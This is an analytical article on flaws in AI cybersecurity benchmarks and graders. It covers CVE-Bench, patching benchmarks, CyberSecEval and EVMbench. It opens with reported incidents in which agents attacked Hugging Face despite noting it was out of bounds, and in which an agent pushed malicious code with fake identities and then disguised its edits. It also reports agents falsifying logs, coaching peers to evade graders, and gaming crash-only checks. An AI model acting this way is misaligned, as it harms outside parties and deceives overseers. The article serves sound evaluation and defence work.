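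The incident is also strong evidence that the agents disregarded limits. METR found many transcripts in which agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and none in which an agent decided the attack was permitted. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

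The impossible tasks explain why so many agents looked for another route, but not why agents continued after recognizing that the route was out of bounds, instead of reporting that the task was impossible, as a person could.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a second case from the same month, in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. The agents did not have to escape the test environment to reach outsiders, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

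| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of 19 actions makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because one agent took most of them in a sustained effort.

A badly specified task explains more of this case. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Some of the conduct was a mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model took two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.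 But agents also acted out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to blame on an unclear prompt. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic's evaluations provide a clearer example of bad specification. Siddik compares the Hugging Face case with three incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed the systems of real organizations. The prompt had described the environment as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet. If an agent attacks a real company after being told that everything is simulated, the attack is evidence of its skill but much weaker evidence of whether it respects limits.

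### Are cheating and competence the same ability?

Abdelnabi and colleagues say that in security tests, cheating and competence come from the same underlying capability. This is true of the technical skill involved, since an agent that can break out of a container has shown the sort of ability the benchmark is meant to measure. But it is wrong as a general claim, because a model that is able to cheat won't necessarily do so.

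A model's hacking skill does not by itself determine whether it cheats. On Cybench, agents cheated by copying a flag from a write-up, which takes little skill, and several capable models stopped cheating when the prompt forbade it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. When OpenAI replaced the plain research prompt with the system prompt and harness of Codex, its commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level. The new instructions probably did not remove the model's hacking ability, so most of the change must be in how the model used that ability.

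OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research setup. METR reports that the company locked away the research model after the incident, so the experiments may have used a different one. The experiments would be more convincing with solve rates from the same runs, because a harness that made the model worse at every task would also reduce break-ins. Still, the result fits the Cybench evidence that a skilled model can stay in bounds.

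A test should therefore record skill and conduct separately. A grader that checks only the flag merges four different outcomes into two scores:

| | Agent stays in bounds | Agent goes out of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag | Scores 1, with good evidence of the intended skill | Scores 1, though the flag may not reflect the intended skill |
| No right flag | Scores 0, with no evidence of the skill | Scores 0, even if the agent broke into a real company |

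Different readers need different parts of this record. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with a model should care most about skill, since criminals will not prompt it to behave. A company that plans to let an agent test its network also needs to know about the agent's conduct. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that no existing benchmark tests whether an agent is both effective at security work and safe to deploy. Evaluators should also record which tasks are solvable, because failure on an impossible task is not evidence about skill.

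### Markers, budgets and outside monitoring

An evaluator can detect an attack on the test by planting markers, which Abdelnabi and colleagues call canaries. These are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a marker appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it should not have, and the evaluator should not trust its score. Markers take little effort to add and produce few false alarms if the evaluator places them well.

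However, these markers reveal only intrusions into the places where someone has planted them. The OpenAI agents worked out the flags instead of reading them from a store of answers, so a marker next to the stored answers would not have detected that method. An agent could also read a marker and avoid repeating it. The agents on the message board took a similar precaution when they warned newcomers not to look at the derived flag for their own task, because they expected the grader to search the transcript for its first appearance.

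Evaluators can also tell an agent to cheat on the test before they rely on it, and give the agent a budget of, for example, $10,000. If the agent cannot break the environment for that sum, and honest agents can solve the tasks for less, the scores are more likely to reflect ability. This might well have exposed the weakness in ExploitGym's flags, since the agents found it so quickly.

The right budget is hard to choose. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those on the message board shared their discoveries, so a budget based on a single agent would have been far too small. METR's investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits just to analyse the incident. A pass is also valid only until a stronger model arrives. Abdelnabi and colleagues present the method as an improvement, not a guarantee.

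Their broadest proposal is to monitor the whole run from outside the agent's environment, including the files it opens, the tools it uses and the code it writes. This would also catch errors that don't involve cheating. In another BrokenBench example, an agent writes a faulty program to test its target. The program crashes, the agent reports a flaw in the target, and the grader awards the point because it checks only for a crash. A record of where the crash occurred would show that the bug was in the agent's own program.

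Monitoring from outside an agent's environment matters because agents can interfere with the records inside it. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Unless the company keeps a separate set of logs, that is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts.

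Even an accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI's staff found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. The company took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. It did not detect the activity that followed until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on July 25. AISI is now introducing monitoring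 that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. Siddik recommends that evaluators also test every network route beforehand and decide who has the authority to pause the evaluation.

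## CVE-Bench and automated patching: when the grader accepts the wrong result

Graders check for a visible sign of success, such as a flag, because success itself is usually hard to confirm. Confirming that an agent exploited a particular flaw requires tracing its commands through the target's code, and confirming that it repaired one requires showing that no input can still trigger the flaw. It is much easier to check whether a file has appeared on a server or whether a program still crashes. These checks give the wrong result when the sign appears even though the agent failed, or when the agent succeeds without producing the sign.

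Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned this problem into a list of things to inspect, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

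A driving test lacks task validity if a candidate can pass by staying parked, and it lacks outcome validity if the examiner passes a candidate who crashes. Because each condition is an "if and only if", it can fail in both directions, so a faulty benchmark may reject good work as well as accept bad work.

In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks that the booking database has not changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

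Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The ten are not a random sample, and a flaw on the checklist may affect many tasks or almost none, so these counts do not measure how wrong the scores were.

### Crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw

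*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications. Each of its 40 tasks uses a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. Each task includes a reference exploit that reproduces the flaw and containers that run the vulnerable application. Depending on the prompt, the agent either gets a description of the flaw or has to find it unaided. It passes by causing a specified effect on the target, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive.

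In one task that CAISI describes, GPT-4o had to write a specially formatted request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, the model flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass. Hamin and Edelman report that 4.8 percent of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench contain a success of this type. That version has 15 tasks, some of them private.

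CAISI treats the 4.8 percent figure as a lower bound because its transcript review may have missed cases. The figure is also a share of all attempts, so the share of passes that were false must be higher. For example, if agents had passed 20 percent of their attempts, about a quarter of those passes (4.8 / 20) would have been false.

The rate is 16 times the 0.3 percent that CAISI found on Cybench, where only two models cheated successfully. On CVE-Bench, five models passed tasks without exploiting the intended flaw, including GPT-4o, the weakest of the five. Several models also found the same shortcuts in the same tasks. Both findings suggest that the problem lay mostly in those tasks and their graders.

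Flooding a single test server does not show that the agent can exploit the flaw. The server did go down, and a criminal who wants to take a shop's website offline does not care which method works, but a real site may well have protection against floods, so the result is only weak evidence that the agent could take one down. Which validity condition failed depends on how one states the task. If the task was to take the server down, the agent completed it without the intended skill, so task validity failed. Outcome validity failed if the task was to exploit the flaw, because the grader accepted an attempt that had not done so.

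### What CVE-Bench 2.0 changed

Some of the people who built CVE-Bench also wrote the checklist, and they used it to revise their own benchmark. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe two main fixes and several smaller ones:

| Fault in the original | Change | Tasks affected | Reported fall in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents contacted a forbidden server themselves instead of making the application do it | The server accepts traffic only from the application | 3 | Up to 10% |
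| The grader looked for a delay command in the database log, even if the command never ran | The agent must extract data from a specific column | 9 | Up to 32.5% |
| The grader counted a failed login as a success | Corrected | 2 | Not given |
| Anyone could open the administrator's page without a password | Corrected | 1 | Not given |

The second row is about time-based SQL injection. The attacker inserts a command into a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, then works out the data from the delays. The old grader searched the log for the pause command, so it could count an attack as successful even if the attacker extracted no data. The new grader requires the stolen data, which is much closer to what the attack is for.

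The reported falls are easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues say that the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33 percent "in absolute terms", which sounds like a fall of 33 percentage points in the overall score. That is impossible if the fix affects only nine of the 40 tasks:

- Largest possible fall from nine tasks: 9 / 40 = 22.5 points
- Largest possible fall from three tasks: 3 / 40 = 7.5 points

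The percentages presumably describe the affected tasks or some other smaller set. The first published scores also suggest this, since they were too low to fall by 32.5 points. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on security agents that lists past CVE-Bench results, reports scores of 7 to 12.5 percent for the original agents.

None of the changes that Zhu, Kellermann and Kang list is aimed at the shortcut that CAISI found, so an evaluator who adopts version 2.0 should not assume that a crashed server now proves an exploit. Version 2.1.0 is stricter about file uploads. It no longer counts uploading an arbitrary file as a success and requires the agent to run code on the server, which is stronger evidence because an uploaded file may never run.

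The corrected version of CVE-Bench, 2.0, was out by November 2025, but *CyberEvolver* lists a 90 percent score for GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026 that OpenAI obtained on version 1.0. The two main faults affect at most 12 of the 40 tasks, so they could have inflated that score by up to 30 percentage points, and a reader cannot tell whether the true figure is nearer 90 percent or 60.

### Patches that stop the crash

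Patches are harder to grade than exploits. A single working exploit proves that an attack is possible, but a patch is good only if no input triggers the flaw and the program still works correctly. Many benchmarks test only the proof of concept, an input that crashed the original program, and pass the patch if the program no longer crashes.

At Northwestern University, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured what this check misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. When maintainers fix a bug, they often add tests that describe how the repaired code should behave. Le and colleagues took those tests and kept them from the agents. They then graded each patch in four steps:

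1. Rebuild the program with the patch.
2. Run the crashing input ten times.
3. Run the tests that the project already had.
4. Add the maintainers' new tests and run the suite again.

The maintainers' own fix had to pass all four steps before a bug could enter the dataset. The results for three Claude models were:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Crash stopped, but new tests failed |
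|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases but passed the maintainers' tests in 68. A grader that checked only the crash would have accepted 33 of the 44 patches that failed those tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they would have caught few of the 33.

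#### Two repairs of the same PHP bug

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. PHP's range() function takes two values and lists the values from the first to the second, so range(1, 4) returns 1, 2, 3, 4. PHP gives each type of value a code, which is 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string of text and 7 for an array. If either input had a code of 6 or more, the faulty version added the two codes. It treated both inputs as numbers if the sum was below 12, and as strings otherwise.

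The test assumed that only two strings could reach 12. But range(9.9, []), which combines a decimal number with an empty array, also reaches it:

5 + 7 = 12

PHP then tried to read a number as if it were text, and crashed.

The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch could keep the sum and return an error just before the crash whenever either input is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. They differ on range(9.9, '0'), a valid call for which PHP should convert the character '0' to a number and return a list. The maintainers' patch does this, but the defensive patch returns an error. The maintainers' new test checks for the exact list, so only their patch passes.

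A website that relied on such calls would stop working after the defensive patch, but it would no longer be open to this crash. Le and colleagues call a fix that silences the crash but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. That is too strong for this example, since many administrators would accept a broken corner case to close a hole that attackers could use. The 61 percent figure does not separate patches that left a program open to attack from patches that made it safe but changed its behaviour, and a security team would want to know the difference.

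#### Are models only learning to hide the symptom?

In Le and colleagues' table, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the share of maintainers' tests passed rose by 16.9. The gap between the two shrank from 33.9 points to 29.5, which contradicts their conclusion that models have improved much faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying the maintainers. The gap did widen between Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5, so the conclusion is true of that step but not of the whole period. However, a crash-only score does make the task look nearly solved when four patches in ten still fail the stricter test.

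Another of their experiments gives better evidence that agents tailor their patches to the grader's check when they can see it. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs with and without access to the crashing program that the grader would use. With access, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of its patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

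*PatchBench* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. On average, 83.1 percent of their patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3 percent of the tasks once the grader also checked the program's behaviour. Typical failures included badly formed output and wrongly decoded values. The first figure is a share of patches and the second a share of tasks, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

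The absolute rates may not carry over to other software. Le and colleagues included only bugs whose fix came with new tests and whose project they could build and test in under half an hour, so well-maintained projects are probably overrepresented. Some of the fixes may also have been in the models' training data. But other benchmarks use the weaker grader too. Three of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) judge a patch solely by whether one exploit input still triggers an error report.

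### When the benchmark rejects good work

The Northwestern team also found errors that make agents look worse than they are. In one case, an agent correctly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and updated the project's test file to cover the repair, which is good practice. The maintainers had changed the same lines of that file, so the evaluation software failed to insert their tests and the grader marked the repair as wrong.

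Such collisions appeared in about 32 percent of cases in one full run. The grader must have rejected a smaller share of correct repairs, since some of those patches would have failed anyway. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests. Their survey found that SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairing software, inserts its tests without handling such conflicts.

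A second fault made the agent look slow. Claude Code, the commercial agent in these runs, sent each command to a smaller model for a safety check. The researchers did not know this and had not connected that model, so each command waited about two minutes before the check timed out. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the 30-minute limit for an attempt. The agent's transcript did not show the cause, and the researchers found it only by examining the traffic between the agent and the models. The delays affected large projects most because they require more commands, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that the model cannot handle large projects.

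Instructions can also change the score. Le and colleagues ran all 112 bugs with Sonnet 4.0 twice, once with the scripts for building and testing each project and once without:

| Language | Bugs | Crashes stopped without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 18 (72.0%) | 23 (92.0%) |
| Go | 62 | 45 (72.6%) | 43 (69.4%) |
| Rust | 25 | 20 (80.0%) | 21 (84.0%) |

The 20-point gain for C/C++ makes sense because those projects have no common build procedure, whereas Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can guess. Without the scripts, the score partly measures how well an agent works out an unfamiliar build system. A project's maintainers know how to build it and could tell the agent, so for them the lower score understates what the agent can do.

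But the 20-point difference is only five bugs, and each condition was run only once. Even if the instructions helped on five bugs and hurt on none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6 percent of the time. The effect is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating. The scripts also did little to improve the quality of the repairs, since the number of C/C++ patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from seven to nine.

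Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests that buyers of repair tools ask vendors what the prompt said about building the code, how the test counted timeouts, and whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's history. The last question matters because one agent in the study found the official fix on the web, and another copied the same change from an older fix in the project's history.

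### CyberSecEval: a detector that chose its own questions

An earlier dispute about a grader concerned Meta's CyberSecEval, which measures, among other things, how often models write insecure code. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reported that models suggested vulnerable code in 30 percent of its tests on average. The grader was a static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Meta estimated that 96 percent of the code the analyser flagged was insecure (its precision) and that it caught 79 percent of the insecure code (its recall).

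The questions also came from the same analyser, which searched open-source code for insecure passages. In one type of test, the model received the ten lines before such a passage and had to continue the code. In the other, it received an instruction that a language model had written to elicit similar code. The analyser then judged the result. The questions therefore could not test for any type of flaw that the analyser's rules did not cover.

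*Rethinking CyberSecEval* (Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, 2024) found that the analyser's rules were narrow. The rules for Semgrep, one of its pattern-matching tools, covered about 5 percent of the industry standard, in half as many languages. Gaps like these make models look safer than they are.

The questions had the opposite effect. Hariharan and colleagues found that 23.5 percent of the instructions explicitly referred to an insecure practice. One asked the model to fill an array with random integers using rand(), a standard C function, but the analyser flagged any use of rand() as insecure. The function's output is predictable, which is dangerous for generating passwords but harmless for most arrays. A model could pass only by ignoring the instruction. Removing such instructions raised the models' scores by 8.3 to 13.1 percent. Removing comments that mentioned insecure practices from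 the other type of test raised scores by 12.2 to 22.2 percent.

Meta's 96 percent precision is compatible with these findings. It shows that people agreed with the analyser about which code was insecure, but not that the model would have written that code without prompting. The 30 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often models write insecure code in ordinary use. Because some errors raise it and others lower it, it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

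Before this criticism appeared, Meta had already widened the suite with *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), which tested a broader range of models' risks and abilities and emphasized what models do over what they know. The added tests did not resolve the later complaint about leading questions, and they cannot correct earlier scores.

### High scores without solving a task

In April 2026, Hao Wang and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score well on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. They built the agent to exploit weaknesses in how the benchmarks were scored. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that it scored 100 percent or nearly that on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

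The researchers blame a lack of isolation between the agent and the software that scores it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues had already found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by tampering with the tests. The Berkeley audit showed that the weakness was common among benchmarks that companies use to rank their best models.

The audit does not show that published scores on these benchmarks are false, because the Berkeley agent was meant to find shortcuts, while an ordinary agent is trying to do the task and may never look for one. CAISI's 4.8 percent measures what agents did during ordinary tests, whereas Berkeley's 100 percent measures what the benchmarks would have allowed. A company that wanted to cheat could get close to 100 percent, and so might a more capable model that learned during training that shortcuts earn high scores.

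Evaluators can also use such attacks to check a benchmark before they rely on it, as the Dagstuhl article proposed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) describes BenchJack, a program that automates this check. It maps how a benchmark computes its scores, scans for flaws and then builds a working exploit to confirm them. This avoids most of the human effort that a checklist requires for each new benchmark. The exploit also shows how many points a flaw is worth, which a checklist does not.

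### What better graders can fix

Most of the faults above have a specific cause that an evaluator can remove. A grader can require an effect that only the intended attack could produce, such as data from a particular column. It can also restore test files before using them, and report a timeout as a timeout instead of a failed repair. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort. If that agent scores above zero, something is wrong.

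The maintainers' tests are a better check than a single crashing input, but passing them does not prove that a patch is correct, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. Elsewhere they call the pass rate on these tests a lower bound on patch quality, which is not true in general. The tests can reject a sound repair because they require one particular behaviour, which makes the rate too low, but they can also accept a bad repair because they omit a dangerous input, which makes it too high.

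More tests reduce the second risk but cannot remove it, because a program usually accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take roughly 10²² years.

Evaluators can instead try a random sample, and statistics then limits how common a failure can be. If *n* random inputs cause no failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3 / *n*:

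(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After a million clean tests, fewer than about three inputs in a million should fail. That is reassuring about accidents but much less so about attacks, because attackers search for an input that fails instead of choosing inputs at random, and one may be enough.

Random tests can also miss a class of inputs. KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors, varied the values in each program's inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues added tests for such cases, they found the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

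A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for a property that someone has written down. PHP's large test suite did not check what range(9.9, '0') should return until after the developers had fixed the crash.

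## EVMbench: wrong labels and answers the model may have read

A test of how well agents find flaws needs a list of the actual flaws, and any error in the list affects the score. EVMbench is a benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. OpenAI and Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, released it on February 18, 2026, with 120 high-severity flaws from 40 past audits. Most come from Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. A few come from security work on Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. These are presumably the tasks "from unreleased contracts" that Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), mentions.

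OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three types of task:

- **Detect:** the agent writes a report on the code, and a language model checks whether the report contains each flaw on the list.
- **Patch:** the agent repairs the flaw without breaking the contract.
- **Exploit:** the agent drains a contract's funds on a local test blockchain, and a program checks the balances.

According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best results at launch were 72 percent for exploiting flaws, 41.5 percent for patching them and 45.6 percent for detecting them. The exploit figure covers only a selected subset of the 120 flaws. That subset contained 24 flaws when Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the exploit tasks in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*.

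### Four attacks that do not work

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the list in March 2026. It concluded that at least four flaws labelled high severity could not be exploited.

According to one of the four entries, an attacker can drain a deposit by making a subtraction go below zero. In older versions of Solidity, the language of these contracts, the result would wrap around to an enormous number:

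5 − 8 → 2²⁵⁶ − 3

Since version 0.8, Solidity reverts the transaction instead, and this contract requires version 0.8.20 or later. Another entry describes cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order that has no owner. Existing checks also block the other two attacks.

In a detect task, an agent gains a point for reporting one of these flaws and loses one for correctly judging the code safe. In an exploit task, a false entry would lower every agent's score, because no agent could carry out the attack. OpenZeppelin did not report which models had named the four flaws, so nobody outside the project knows how many points the models gained from them.

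The effect on the total can still be limited. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detect score in the retest by Peng and colleagues, with 57 of 120 flaws (47.5 percent). Without the four entries, its score would be:

- If it had reported all four: 53 / 116 = 45.7%
- If it had reported none: 57 / 116 = 49.1%

It would stay in first place either way, since the runner-up found 45 flaws. Lower down, only four flaws separated sixth place from fourteenth. Four bad labels could therefore reorder the middle of this leaderboard, as OpenZeppelin claims, but not the top.

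A better grader would not fix the wrong labels. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5, the language model that grades the detect tasks, on 120 reports altered to describe the wrong flaw, and it accepted only three. It is good at matching a report to the benchmark's list of flaws, but it does not check whether that list is correct.

OpenZeppelin looked only at audits from after August 2025, so its review does not give an error rate for the whole list. It also warns that findings from contests need expert review, although all four errors were in the Tempo tasks, not the contest ones. The company sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, which gives it a reason to find fault with a benchmark that promotes automated auditing. But it bases its objections on specific features of public code, which any Solidity programmer can check.

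Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied in public. OpenAI now says the benchmark has 117 flaws and the best exploit score is 71.0 percent, but doesn't explain the change. It may have removed some of the disputed entries, or the change may be unrelated. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench*, published in April 2026, still uses the longer list of 120 flaws, so two scores on "EVMbench" may come from different lists.

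### Real flaws missing from the list

The auditors' list may also omit real flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that when an agent reports a flaw that isn't on the list, it has no reliable way to tell whether the auditors missed it or the agent raised a false alarm. EVMbench therefore scores only recall, the share of listed flaws that the agent finds, and ignores everything else in the report.

Nethermind, which sells an auditing agent, uses a stricter rule in its internal test and counts every finding not on the list as a false alarm. Suppose a contract has 12 flaws and the list contains 10 of them. An agent reports 10 findings: seven are on the list, two are real flaws the auditors missed, and one is wrong.

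| | Measured against the list | Measured against the code |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of findings that are real) | 7 / 10 = 70% | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Recall | 7 / 10 = 70% | 9 / 12 = 75% |

The agent made one mistake, but the test reports three. Two of those are flaws that it found and the auditors did not.

EVMbench's rule avoids this error but rewards agents that report everything. An agent with 200 findings, eight of them on the list, would score 80 percent and beat the first agent, even though someone would have to check the other 192. Nethermind reports 67 percent recall for its product on EVMbench but not the number of false alarms. Three of the 40 code repositories were also in Nethermind's internal test, so the company may have tuned the product on them.

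### What exposure proves

EVMbench runs without internet access, so agents cannot look up answers during a test as they did on Cybench, but a model may have read the answers in training. Peng and colleagues report that about 36 of the 40 repositories come from contests that ended before August 2025. OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The benchmark includes a hidden marker so that developers can exclude its files from future training data, but the original audit reports were already public without it.

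This shows that the models had an opportunity to learn the answers, but not that they remember them. A model that read a report about a missing permission check may also have learned to recognize the same mistake in other contracts, as human auditors do. Unlike a memorized answer, that skill is useful on new code.

Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorized the answers. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter out false alarms, gave three models only the file names from a public set of test programs and asked which programs were vulnerable. The models were right 49.8 to 51.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They probably had not memorized the answers by file name, but they might still have recognized the code.

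A more common method compares a model's scores on flaws published before and after its cutoff. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2025. It finds 30 of 50 earlier flaws and 15 of 50 later ones, a gap of 30 percentage points that looks like memorization. Then someone sorts the flaws by difficulty:

| | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the cutoff | 28 of 40 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
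| Published after the cutoff | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The model does equally well on old and new flaws of the same difficulty. Its lower score on the later set is entirely due to that set having more hard flaws.

When nobody has rated the difficulty, a second model can serve as a control if its training ended before any of the flaws were published. If the control finds 40 percent of the earlier flaws and 30 percent of the later ones, difficulty probably explains about 10 points of the first model's gap:

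(60 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 20

The remaining 20 points may come from exposure. This estimate assumes that harder flaws reduce both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true if the control model is much weaker.

#### Comparisons of old and new tasks

Real comparisons have found gaps in both directions. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4 percent of the challenges in an older CTF benchmark but only 6.3 percent in five live competitions. They suspect contamination, but the live challenges may simply have been harder. In another experiment, they told agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the assignment, and the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorization, because the instruction could also have discouraged agents from using general knowledge, and a model may be unable to identify the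 source of its answer.

*SEC-bench* (2025) compared each model's performance on 15 tasks from before its cutoff and 15 from after it. On patching, GPT-4o did 6.7 points better on the later tasks and Claude 3 Haiku did 6.7 points worse. With 15 tasks in each group, a 6.7-point difference is one task, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect.

Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it, or 65 percent, compared with 47.5 percent on EVMbench's older flaws. This does not rule out memorization on the older set, since the newer flaws may have been easier to find. Each case had only one flaw, which thieves had already found, and all or nearly all of the agents detected the flaw in six cases.

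The gap was reversed for exploitation. The best agent scored 61.1 percent on EVMbench's tasks, but five agents failed to carry out a profitable attack in any of 110 attempts on the real cases. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) quotes Zhou, a co-founder of the security firm BlockSec, describing this as "Exploit success: 0%". Memorization may have contributed to the gap, but the setup for the real cases was also stricter. Agents had to work with a copy of the real blockchain's state, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit within six hours, without hints. The 0% result also covers only models available in early March 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones.

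A better test of memorization would keep the flaw but change how the code looks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend that evaluators choose in advance changes that leave the required skill intact, such as new names and numbers, then compare scores on the original and altered tasks. For a smart contract, an evaluator could rename the functions and rearrange the code. Difficulty should stay about the same, so a large drop in score would suggest that the model relied on familiar text. Angulo and colleagues call such a drop evidence but not proof.

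### Why security tests age quickly

A test built from known software flaws becomes less useful once people respond to the flaws. Maintainers repair them, researchers explain them online, and the next models are trained on the explanations. Attackers also change their methods when old ones stop working. For example, Solidity 0.8 began blocking one common attack by default, so a test full of such attacks would now measure a skill that is less useful on newer contracts.

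Researchers who study intrusion detection, the automatic recognition of attacks in network traffic, kept using obsolete datasets for decades. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* dates these datasets to the early 1990s, but the best-known one, KDD Cup 99, is slightly newer. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) explains that it consists of simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory captured in 1998. The traffic imitated a US Air Force network.

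The dataset was old, and about 90 percent of its original test records were redundant. Some records also appeared in both the training and test data, according to *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), so a detector could succeed by recognizing records it had already seen. In 2009, researchers released NSL-KDD, a version that addressed the duplication but still used the 1998 traffic.

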